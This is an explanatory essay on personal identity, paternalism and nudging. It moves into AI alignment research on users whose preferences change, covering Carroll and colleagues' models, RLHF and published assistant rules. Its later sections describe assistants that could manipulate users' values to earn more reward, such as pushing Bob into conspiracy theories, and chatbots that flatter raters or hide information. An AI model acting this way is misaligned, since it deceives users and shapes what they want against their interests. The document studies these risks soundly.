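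When the later self lacks capacity, it matters whether she will regain it. A woman recovering from mania can tell her doctors that they were wrong to detain her, and can rewrite her directive before the next episode. Reversibility is valuable mainly because it allows this kind of correction. Giving Margo antibiotics is also reversible, since treatment can be stopped later, but she will never be able to reconsider the directive herself. The case for treating her has to rest on the life she would enjoy, and that case seems strong enough to outweigh a directive written by someone who expected to be miserable. If she were in constant distress, the directive should prevail.

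It is often hard to tell a lapse from a change of values at the time, and whoever prefers the earlier instruction should not be the one to decide. The Russian's wife could call his new opinions a sickness, and a psychiatrist could say the same of a patient who likes being manic. It is safer to have the person describe the signs of a lapse in advance, as Dutch directives do, and have an independent doctor judge whether they are present.

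The woman's brother has no such signs. She has capacity, the money is hers, and she is the one who will have less at 65. He might ask her to wait a week, which would do her little harm and would show whether she is acting on impulse. If she still wants the papers after that, he should give them back.

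## May others protect a later self from a present choice?

The woman's brother should return her papers because she is deciding about her own money and old age. But if her self at 65 is in some ways like another person, by returning them he may be helping her take someone else's savings. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that others may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to other people, but not simply for the adult's own good. So it matters whether harming one's later self counts as harming someone else.

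### Imprudence as a moral wrong

Parfit imagines a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit proposes that great imprudence is morally wrong. He cannot call every such choice irrational, since he thinks people can rationally care less about a distant self. Calling the boy imprudent is not enough of a criticism either. To anyone who no longer thinks imprudence irrational, the word merely describes him, as "unchaste" does to people who see nothing wrong with unchastity.

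One defense of this is that the boy increases the suffering in the world, and that it is no excuse that the suffering will be his own. Another is that people have special obligations to their later selves, as they do to their children, patients or clients. Parfit thinks both ideas are easier to accept if we think of a life as a series of selves. The boy regards the man he will become much as he regards his friends' aged parents. Like future generations, "future selves have no vote", so that man cannot object. Parfit concludes that we ought not to do to our later selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

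This changes the argument about paternalism, which Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that refer only to her own good. People often object to paternalism by claiming a right to be irrational when they harm only themselves. Parfit grants that this has some force, since nobody has a general right to stop others from being irrational. But most people think we may stop someone from doing serious wrong, so the objection fails if great imprudence is seriously wrong. He adds that two other familiar objections still apply: people learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake.

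The example makes the conclusion too easy to accept, because the smoker is a boy, and most people would stop a boy from smoking whatever they thought about identity. A better test is a healthy woman of 40 who takes up smoking after reading the medical evidence.

*The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* (Wilkinson, 2023) distinguishes two principles. *Time-neutral paternalism* would prevent people from doing to themselves, at any time, what it would be wrong to do to others. *Identity-relative paternalism* would do so only when the connections between the present and later self are weak. In one of Wilkinson's cases, James, who is in his late fifties and has health problems, refuses a Covid vaccine because he believes it contains a microchip. He might fall ill within months, when he will have changed very little, so the identity-relative principle gives little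 reason to overrule him. In another case, John rolled dice in his twenties to decide whether to refuse resuscitation in advance, and he has not reviewed the matter since when he collapses at 50. The principle gives more reason to ignore his instructions.

Paternalism counts as preventing harm to another person only under the identity-relative principle. The time-neutral principle could be true even if everyone had an unchanging soul. Strangely, though, the identity-relative principle could allow others to stop the 40-year-old woman from risking her health at 80 but not from risking her life next week.

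### The motorcyclist without a helmet

The American legal scholar Donald Regan (1983), in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment*, had already connected paternalism with identity. In his argument, a motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet may come to care more about safety if he crashes and survives with a serious injury. One could then defend a helmet law as protecting the injured man from the reckless rider. Santa Clara University's *For Your Own Good* gives a simpler version, in which the law protects the rider's future self from a shortsighted choice. Regan wrote that he had reached no general conclusions he was very confident in.

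The injured man would have to change a great deal to count as someone else. In the invented inventory of 20 memories, traits and plans, two selves are strongly connected if they share at least 10. A rider who changes only his attitude to risk still shares 19 with his earlier self. He would have to lose at least 11 to break the strong connection, and regret alone could not change that many. If he counted as someone else merely because he rejected the values behind his earlier choice, then every choice that people come to regret on principle would be a harm to another person.

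The argument for protecting a later self requires a large loss of psychological connectedness that the harm itself does not cause. It therefore fits badly with the deaths and brain injuries that helmet laws are meant to prevent. If the rider dies, there is no later self to suffer. A severe brain injury might destroy enough connections to create a new person, but then a helmet would prevent that person from existing rather than protect him. The argument works better for the smoking boy, because fifty years of ordinary life will weaken his connections whether or not he smokes.

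### Three objections

A stranger who is harmed usually gets nothing in return, whereas a later self also gets the benefits of the choice. At 65, the woman in the pension case would have less money, but she would have memories of the year abroad, perhaps a second language, and a character that the year helped to form. A defender of Parfit could reply that such benefits do not excuse taking something without permission, since nobody may empty a stranger's savings account to pay for his language lessons. But parents often impose burdens on a child for the sake of the adult she will become, and most people accept this.

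It is more reasonable to count the benefits by their worth to the later self. They may well justify a year abroad, but they do little to justify smoking, since a smoker at 65 gains almost nothing from the cigarettes he enjoyed at 15. The later self's approval is weaker evidence, because the choice may have formed the character that approves of it. Anyone who wants to protect her should therefore concentrate on harms that would be bad for her whatever her character, such as illness and poverty. This fits well with Viganò's list of what a later self needs to pursue her own principles.

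The later self also cannot be consulted. People can consent to surgery or a boxing match, and their consent affects whether others should intervene. Parfit treats a later self's inability to speak for herself as a reason to protect her, but it also forces her protectors to guess what she would want, and they may assume she wants what they want. Mill thought people generally know their own interests best.

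Wilkinson answers that James is plainly mistaken about the microchip, and that nobody learns from a fatal error. He also imagines that James has a lifelong intellectual disability and that his mother refuses the vaccine for him, for the same reason. Doctors should overrule her, however well she knows her son. Wilkinson asks whether the two cases are so different. One difference is that James risks his own life, while his mother risks someone else's. That difference would disappear only if James next year were about as separate from James today as he is from his mother, and he clearly is not.

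A third objection is that the argument would license interference with most long-term choices. In the invented inventory, the woman of 30 is strongly connected to her later self only up to some age between 45 and 50. If the end of strong connectedness marked the boundary between self and other, anything she did at 30 that hurt her at 50 would harm another person. Dancers who wear out their knees would be harming other people, and so would academics who spend their twenties earning very little. *Does identity-relative paternalism prohibit (future) self-sacrifice?* (2023) raises a related question about heroic choices. A firefighter who knowingly damages her lungs to rescue strangers does something to her later self that she could not permissibly do to a bystander.

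Parfit can reply that he objects only to great harm that a person imposes on herself for no good reason. This exempts the firefighter, and probably the dancer, but somebody has to decide which reasons are good. If the state decides, people with unusual aims have little protection. If the person herself decides, the rule would apply to hardly anyone who has thought about what she is doing.

### "It's your life"

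In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (1989) doubts that reductionism has the practical consequences Parfit draws from it. He thinks people don't infer from a theory of identity that they should care about their futures, just as they don't love their friends because of such a theory, so giving up the theory need not weaken their concern. Adams cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who accepted reductionism and found she was as interested in persons as before.

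Wolf also points out that a small child has few psychological connections with the adult she will become. If love depended on the strength of such connections, parents would have little reason to discipline a child they love for the sake of an adult they hardly love. But parents usually treat a child's whole life as a project. Adams says he took over this project from his own parents, and that it lets him marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin work that will take twenty years. He accepts that someone might rationally care less about a less connected future, but he thinks it is also reasonable to care about one's future regardless of the ordinary fading of connections.

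The same way of life gives people authority over their futures. Others say "It's your life" about many of a person's decisions, and Adams thinks that person has a right to some control over what happens next. He claims only a strong presumption that it is reasonable to go on living this way, and a great enough change in our beliefs could override that presumption.

Adams also uses the reversed story of the Russian landowner to test whether people treat different selves as different people. In this version, a conservative husband later wants to give his land away, and his wife has promised him that she will stop him. If her views have changed with his, Adams too thinks he can release her from the promise. Adams then supposes that she made the promise to her late father-in-law, who left them the land. In that case she would probably feel bound by a promise her husband cannot cancel, even if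 the peasants' needs outweigh it. The promise is equally bad in both cases and she has changed just as much, so it seems to matter that her father-in-law really was someone else.

A defender of Parfit could say that later selves have a stronger claim than earlier ones because they can still suffer, and that the smoking boy has never made his whole life a project. Adams admits that he too might have lived more for the moment if his parents had neglected him. These replies show that the boy's future suffering gives others a reason to care about what he does, but not that his future belongs to someone else. An adult who neglects her later self may be acting wrongly, but she still has more authority over her own old age than over anybody else's.

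### Better off as judged by themselves

Governments and employers can influence a choice without forbidding anything, such as by listing the healthier dishes first on a cafeteria menu. Thaler and Sunstein call this a *nudge*, and propose that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". To apply this test, Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, we imagine asking a person about the nudge afterwards, when she has had time to reflect, has all the relevant evidence and is reasoning without error. The nudge is legitimate if she would be glad of both her choice and the nudge itself. The second condition is needed because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

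Suppose someone nudges a worker into raising her pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month. Whether the nudge is justified may depend on whether we treat her impatience as an error to remove or as part of what she wants. Economists face the same difficulty when they judge the welfare of people with inconsistent preferences.

Paul and Sunstein raised a different worry, that a nudge can pass the test by changing the values of the person who judges it. If a government nudges someone who wants to stay childless into adopting, he will probably come to love the child and be glad of the nudge. Pettigrew shows that asking him both before and after is not enough, because someone might prefer parenthood at both times and still value his life much less once he is a parent. Pettigrew proposes asking at both times, but judging each option by the weighted sum from his theory of changing selves. The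 table uses his numbers, with three-quarters of the weight on the present self. A person who stays childless keeps his present values.

| | Present value of childlessness | Present value of parenthood | Value of parenthood once a parent | Weighted value of childlessness | Weighted value of parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would become a happy parent | 12 | 8 | 128 | 12 | 38 |
| Would become an unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | 120 | 99 |

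The repaired test rightly rejects nudging the man who would be unhappy. But it allows the government to nudge the other man into parenthood, even though he now prefers to stay childless. With these numbers, parenthood scores higher as long as he gives his later self more than a thirtieth of the weight. The stronger the attachment a nudge creates, the more easily it passes the test, so Paul and Sunstein's worry remains.

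As a safeguard, Pettigrew requires that the weights be the person's own. If she has not set any, the government needs strong evidence of how she would set them. Without that evidence, it would be choosing her ends for her, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools. He admits that such evidence is hard to get, and that many people have never considered how much weight to give their retired selves. In practice, few nudges that change people's values would therefore pass his test.

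Pettigrew also gives a reason to resist Parfit's move from the claim that a choice is immoral to the claim that others may interfere with it. People sometimes criticise those who fail to save as if they were callous towards their later selves. But governments do not nudge people away from romantic infidelity, because some wrongs are none of their business. If saving for old age is their business, Pettigrew thinks they should pass a law, such as one making pensions compulsory.

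It is hard to say whether a nudge that changes someone's values violates her autonomy. Many philosophers say that people are autonomous if they would endorse their preferences on reflection. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks when they must endorse them. An addict may count as autonomous if people need only endorse their preferences while they hold them, but if they must do so earlier, many people whose values changed when they became parents will not. He also asks whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. An app that closes social media after five minutes takes an option away from a later self, but it may help the person run her life as she wants.

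Pettigrew does not claim to solve these problems, which also arise in the case of the smoking boy. If autonomy belongs to each self, stopping him takes autonomy from one self to protect another. If it belongs to the whole person, stopping him might preserve his ability to direct his life at 65.

### From informing to preventing

People who want to protect a later self have milder options than force. In the pension case, each of the following steps deprives the woman of something different.

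| Means | Example | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Telling her what the 20,000 could be worth at 65 | Nothing, if the figures are honest |
| Asking | Asking what she expects to live on | A little time |
| Delaying | Holding her application for a week | The chance to act at once |
| Refusing to help | Declining to fill in the forms | One possible helper |
| Preventing | Blocking the withdrawal | The choice itself |

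Informing and asking need very little justification, and people sometimes have a duty to do both. Wilkinson thinks James's friends should try to dissuade him and his doctor has a professional responsibility to advise him.

A delay needs more justification, but that justification does not depend on treating the later self as another person. Mill wrote that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger, he may decide for himself whether to take the risk. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes this position as allowing interference only when the person's decision has a defect. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly thought the law could restrict self-harming conduct that was less than substantially voluntary, as *Joel Feinberg and the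 Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains. The week's wait that the woman's brother might ask for gives time to find out whether her decision has such a defect. If it has none, there is no reason to delay her further.

Refusing to help can be paternalistic too. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* covers omissions as well as acts, if they limit someone's liberty or interfere with her decision. But declining to help generally needs less justification than stopping someone. A friend who will not fill in the forms leaves the woman free to do it herself or ask somebody else, so his refusal would harm her less if he were wrong about what is good for her. He is also deciding how to use his own time, which her authority over her life does not cover. And he may have reasons unrelated to her good. Wilkinson notes that a doctor who refuses a treatment he thinks harmful may also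 be saving resources for other patients.

These reasons weaken if the helper is the only one available or has a duty to act. Only the pension fund can release the money, so if it refuses a valid request, it stops her from going as surely as a law would. A friend who falsely says the forms are impossible to complete interferes with her decision by deceiving her, which is more than declining to help.

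Preventing a competent adult from making her own choice needs the strongest justification, and weak connections with her later self do not provide it. A general rule, such as a minimum age for withdrawing a pension, is easier to defend than an official's judgement about a particular person, because the rule applies to everyone and citizens can debate it beforehand. People who are 65 can vote on such a rule and say what it would have been worth to them. This gives later selves some of the representation that Parfit thought they lacked.

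## Which of a user's selves can an AI assistant be designed to serve?

The woman's brother can wait a week to see whether she still wants her papers, but the developers of an AI assistant must decide in advance how it will respond to people who change their minds. A common method is to specify a *reward function*, which scores each action the assistant might take in each situation, with higher numbers for better results. They then train the assistant to follow a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible. A single reward function suits a user whose wants stay the same.

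In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, a user with health problems who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant could obey either request, but it could also change what she wants. Suppose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It will then support her unhealthy eating, and she will end up genuinely satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

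### A user with several reward functions

The standard model of such a task has a set of situations, a set of actions, the chances of moving from one situation to another, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set of mental states for the user, each with its own reward function. The assistant's actions can change the user's mental state as well as her situation.

A state of mind here includes anything that affects how the user judges the assistant, such as her values, beliefs and moods. The model therefore represents a craving for chips in the same way as a considered decision to stop dieting. Carroll and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that current methods of learning what people want cannot reliably tell the two apart.

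If one policy is best according to every reward function the user might have, the developers can choose it. Otherwise, they need to decide which of her states should judge each step. Let *R*(*θ*, *t*) be the reward the user would give to step *t* if she were in state *θ*. She starts in state *θ*₀, is in state *θ*ₜ at step *t*, and ends in state *θ*ₙ. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. When the outcome is uncertain, the assistant maximises the objective's average value.

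| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ *R*(*θ*ₜ, *t*) | The user at each step judges that step |
| Final reward | Σₜ *R*(*θ*ₙ, *t*) | The user at the end judges every step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ *R*(*θ*₀, *t*) | The user at the start judges every step |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ *P*(*θ* at step *t* if the assistant does nothing) × *R*(*θ*, *t*) | The user as she would have been without the assistant |
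| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ *R*(*θ*ₜ, *t*), using only policies that leave her changes as they would have been without the assistant | The user at each step |
| Myopic reward | *R*(*θ*ₜ, *t*) for the current step alone | The user at that step |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ *R*(*p*, *t*), where *p* is a state the developers choose | The self the developers think is right |
| Unambiguously desirable | No single sum. Every state must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one state and worse for none | Every self the user could become |

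Initial reward resembles the present-aim theory, except that the present is fixed at the moment the assistant starts work, whereas a person who follows the theory acts on her new aims once she has them. Carroll and colleagues list Parfit among the precedents for initial reward. Real-time reward is closer to Bykvist's later view that how well off someone is during a period depends on her attitude to it at the time. Under final reward, "I'll be glad I did it" is a sufficient reason to act.

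Privileged reward requires developers to pick the correct self, much as economists do when they judge a present-biased person by her long-run preferences. The unambiguously desirable rule resembles Bernheim and Rangel's refusal to rank options when a person's choices conflict, and Lenman's ideal of choices acceptable from every point in a life. The natural shifts, constrained and myopic rewards have no obvious counterpart among theories of personal choice, because they are meant to limit what someone else can do to the user.

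### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an assistant can at each step either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone for a step turns him back. The original Bob scores a step at 10 if the assistant leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and seeing more conspiracy theories at 100. Each Bob also has preferences about what happens while he is in the other state.

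The table compares the two policies over three steps. It also gives the best policy for Derek, an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then dislike the poet's life.

| Objective | Score for leaving Bob alone | Score for always showing him conspiracy theories | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
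|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 | Show him | Leave him alone |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Show him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | 30 | Not allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic (first step) | 10 | −100 | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
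| Privileged, original self | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged, changed self | −300 | 300 | Show him | Leave him alone |
| Unambiguously desirable | Allowed | Not allowed | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under real-time reward, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, but each later one scores 100 because the conspiracy theorist he has become judges it. The total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over two steps it would be 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, so the assistant would have no reason to change him. Under final reward, one step is enough to give it a reason, because the conspiracy theorist also judges the step that changed him.

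Pettigrew's weighted sum, which is not among the eight objectives, counts only the selves who exist in the life being judged. Leaving Bob alone would therefore score 30, since he never changes. Showing him conspiracy theories would score −300*w* + 300(1 − *w*), where *w* is the original Bob's weight in the life in which he changes. An assistant using this sum would leave him alone only if *w* were above 0.45.

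### Why later satisfaction rewards changing the user

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who have two possible reward functions and can change only once. If the changed user would give more reward per step, on average, than the unchanged user ever could, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. Any reward lost in changing her is lost only once, and the higher average reward afterwards eventually outweighs it.

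They argue that some existing systems have similar incentives. A system that recommends videos and learns from clicks is roughly maximising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is closer to maximising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. The chatbot may earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information. These comparisons are simplified, and training can include other safeguards.

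Stopping an assistant from planning far ahead might protect Bob, but a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait earns a recommender system more reward now but later leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations, and the system can account for that later effect only if it has a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

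### How the first self can lock in the rest

Initial reward protects Bob only because he was not a conspiracy theorist at the start. If he had been, the assistant would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stopped believing them by chance, it would try to convince him of them again. Regularly asking him what he wants might not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he was.

An assistant can also lock someone into his current preferences by keeping him from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a human player cares about the score and about delivering plates. Each onion he delivers would make him enjoy delivering onions more. A robot partner that maximises his initial reward has a reason to keep him away from the onions, even when delivering one would improve the score. Such a robot would serve Callard's music student badly, because she is taking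 a class to change how she judges music.

Derek's case shows that serving the first self can also mean changing him. Under initial reward, the assistant turns Derek into a poet and keeps him one, although he now rates every step −10. By his current judgement, the total is about −1,000 after 100 steps and can keep falling without limit. Natural shifts reward has the same result because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant.

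The assistant may not have been wrong to encourage Derek, since people can reasonably want help with ambitions that may make them unhappy. The greater fault is that Derek can't make the assistant stop. Parfit asked whether someone who no longer wants to be a poet has any reason to write poems, but he assumed that the person could still choose whether to write them.

### A rule every self must accept

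The unambiguously desirable rule allows the assistant to act only if no possible self would prefer that it had done nothing. If both Bobs wanted a reminder to renew his passport, the assistant could send one. But it could not show him any conspiracy theories, because the original Bob would object. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the rule may only allow the assistant to do nothing. They suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

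The rule is cautious partly because it gives a veto to every self the user could become, including selves that only manipulation would produce. If an assistant could turn Bob into a fanatic, it would need the fanatic's approval for everything it did, even if it never intended to create him.

Doing nothing also favours one self over another. If Alice's assistant doesn't order her fast food, her earlier self gets what she asked for. If the woman in the pension case asks an assistant to prepare her papers and it does nothing, the money stays where it is, as her self at 25 wanted. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule risks favouring inaction and that inaction can be hard to define.

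### What the mathematics can settle

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has more energy. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the assistant change Bob. No rule that uses only the numbers can give both answers.

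One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer or whether the conspiracy theories work by deceiving Bob. Carroll and colleagues agree that the examples are incomplete, but doubt that developers could record every such fact for every user. Even with a complete record, developers would have to decide which facts make an influence acceptable.

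The result of adding up rewards from different selves also depends on how the selves' scales compare, which was a problem for Pettigrew too. Suppose we divide all the conspiracy theorist's rewards by ten. He still prefers the same things, but seeing more conspiracy theories is now worth only 10 a step, the same as the original Bob assigns to being left alone. The assistant can never make up the initial loss of 100, so under real-time reward it leaves Bob alone, however many steps there are.

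One might object that −100 is too small if the original Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, and that his number should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own number, and the two would keep outbidding each other.

These difficulties with incentives and scales are mathematical and arise whichever self one sympathises with. But mathematics alone cannot establish that the result is bad. Real-time reward goes wrong for Bob only if his original judgement should count for more than his later one, and initial reward goes wrong for Derek only if his unhappiness as a poet should count. Carroll and colleagues say that readers may disagree with their verdicts on these cases. Their finding that all eight objectives have serious faults therefore depends partly on moral judgement, and it does not rule out a better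 ninth objective.

They also prove that developers who have decided how to score a whole history of interactions can turn the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward function, as long as the assistant records that history. Developers still have to decide how to score the history, which is the old question of whose values to follow.

### Has the user changed, or only her answer?

Before an assistant can choose which of a user's selves to serve, it has to determine whether the user has more than one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) tested how stable people's moral answers are over a short period. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts about the patient, such as how many children depended on them and how many years of life a transplant would add.

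Each session contained 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who tossed a coin each time would have done so roughly 35% of the time. Answers were less stable when more of the facts favoured different patients.

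Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Each person's models differed slightly more when the sessions were further apart. Some people relied on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them, but their choices alone could not show which.

This instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were relatively stable. A model trained on an individual's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for the unstable group. The researchers also trained models on a single session and tested them on later sessions. In three of four such tests, the error rate for the unstable group rose with the number of choices people had made since the training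 session.

Few people change their moral values within two weeks, and these were hypothetical choices on an unfamiliar subject, so much of the variation is probably noise or people making up their minds for the first time. The variation therefore gives developers a rough idea of how much a person's answers can change while their values stay the same. An assistant that treated every new answer as the view of a new self would often be choosing between selves that do not exist. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, which might help an assistant tell whether Alice is hungry or has given up her diet for good.

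### Anchored to past preferences

An assistant that learns gradually from a user's past may hold her back when her values do change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with equations and simulations. At each step, the assistant's picture of the user moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards her current values. Her values move a fraction *α* of the way towards that picture, because the assistant influences her, and a fraction *w* towards the values that would best suit current social conditions. If those conditions shift steadily by an amount *v* per step, her values end up trailing behind them by:

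lag = *v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

With *v* = 0.002, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence on her, 0.08 if *α* is 0.1, and 0.24 if *α* is 0.5. The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her is *v*/*λ*, or 0.02, however strongly the assistant influences her. She may therefore keep trusting an assistant that seems to understand her while both of them fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that, in Pettigrew's terms, such an assistant gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

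Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, any increase in the assistant's influence makes the outcome worse. This is less surprising given that the assistant in their model can only pull the user towards her past, and success means having values that suit the present. By that measure, Parfit's young Russian would be doing badly if he stayed a socialist while everyone around him became conservative. The researchers say that they are not making ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. Their equations describe how anchoring could slow a person's change, but not whether she would be better off changing, and they include no data from real users.

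One proposed solution is for the assistant to reduce its influence when the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions. The assistant would then need a standard for what values she ought to have, so the developers would again be choosing a privileged self. Another is for the assistant to learn faster. If *λ* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while *α* stays at 0.1, the lag falls from 0.08 to about 0.05. But an assistant that quickly adopts the user's latest values would also quickly adopt the conspiracy theorist's.

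### Setting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that assistants will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They criticise the "unambiguously desirable" rule because it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They sketch an assistant that maximises an estimate of the user's well-being over the whole interaction, within limits on how it may change her.

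One limit concerns conflict within the user. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and more abstract values. At each step, a measure *D*ₜ records how far these recommend different actions. The assistant must keep the total within a tolerance *ε*:

Σₜ *γ*ᵗ*D*ₜ ≤ *ε*

Here *γ* can give less weight to conflicts further in the future. The limit counts against an assistant that encourages Alice's cravings while she still wants to be healthy. But the assistant could also meet the limit by persuading her to stop caring about her health. A contented conspiracy theorist may have no inner conflict.

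Another limit is that the user should not reject what has happened when she judges it by her final preferences. This protects her from choices she would regret, but it makes the final judgment depend on the self that the assistant has had longest to influence, and Bob would pass this test too.

Kanwal and Tran also want to protect users from manipulation and keep their beliefs grounded in evidence. In Bob's case, an assistant has to rely mainly on these requirements, which do not depend on choosing between his selves. An assistant that deceives someone wrongs her whatever she later comes to value. But many influences, such as a trainer's encouragement, involve no deception, and someone still has to decide how much of this influence to allow.

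### Standards for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that developers should design a general-purpose assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to match its user's preferences, because those preferences change and depend on context. They propose that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on these standards, and that systems with narrower jobs have standards suited to those jobs. The rules developers publish for their assistants could be a step towards such standards if other people had a say in them.

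One advantage of this approach is that people already help one another without a complete theory of changing selves. A good personal trainer knows that a client who complains during an exercise may still want to finish it, and that one who cancels her membership no longer wants him to train her. He knows some things from his role that Diana's numbers don't include, such as what the client asked him to do and how she can end the arrangement.

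People may agree that an assistant should be good and still disagree about whether a good assistant keeps Alice to her earlier instruction or orders the food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by negotiating a standard, which would have some legitimacy even among people who would have preferred a different one. But the negotiators also have only their present values, and may not foresee what they will want from an assistant when they are older.

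Alice and the assistant might agree on a rule like those for self-binding. When she first asks it to refuse her unhealthy food, it could ask how she will cancel the instruction if she changes her mind. She might choose to wait until the following morning, when she is less likely to be acting on a craving. If she asks for a burger that evening, the assistant would remind her of this and decline to order it, though she could still buy one herself. If she cancels the instruction the next day, it would help her order whatever she likes. This rule leaves her present self in charge without treating every craving as a change of mind. It would not help someone like the young Russian, who wants his instruction to hold even if he changes his mind after careful thought.

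## What do today's assistants do when a request and the user's long-term interests conflict?

Alice and her assistant could agree in advance on how to treat her cravings, but most users have made no such agreement. When they ask for something that conflicts with their long-term interests, the assistant's response depends mainly on how its developer trained it and the rules the developer wrote for it.

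### Whose approval counts in training

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually adapt it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Many developers first fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r* so that the scores match people's choices:

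*P*(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Suppose the woman in the pension case asks whether she should cash in her 20,000. In answer A, the assistant praises her courage and offers to start on the forms. In answer B, it mentions the 79,000 and asks what she expects to live on at 65. If 80% of raters prefer A, A scores about 1.4 higher than B, and training moves the assistant towards answers like A. The 80% is invented, and raters might well prefer B. Either way, training uses only the judgement people make when they read the answer, not what the woman would think of it at 65. A rater hired by the developer has even less at stake than the woman does at 30, since neither the trip nor the pension is his.

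Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think this method suits tasks whose success people can judge at once, such as writing code, better than it suits personal advice. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the comforting answer is that the other person is probably just busy. That answer may be reasonable on any one evening. Hearing it for weeks can keep the user from facing her situation, but that harm won't lower the rating of any single answer. Ratings from months later might reveal the harm, but they would be scarce and hard to trace to particular answers. Developers therefore rely on plentiful, immediate ratings, and they also have a commercial reason to keep users satisfied.

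*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism. It acknowledges that some developers also train models on written principles, which reduces the dependence on ratings. But developers still generally apply those principles to one answer at a time.

Training an assistant on immediate ratings favours the self who does the rating, who is not always the impatient one. A man who asks for a diet plan at three in the afternoon may rate the strictest plan highest and hate it by dinner time.

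### The developers' published rules

Anthropic trains its assistant Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, a document about Claude's intended character. When a user gives Claude a task, the company asks it to consider what she wants right now, the goal behind her request, the standards she takes for granted, her autonomy and her wellbeing. Respecting autonomy includes respecting users' right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, for example, it can say so but should then try to fix the bug her way. Concern for her wellbeing means giving weight to her long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

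Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. If she has said that she wants to become a better programmer, the same help may not be in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

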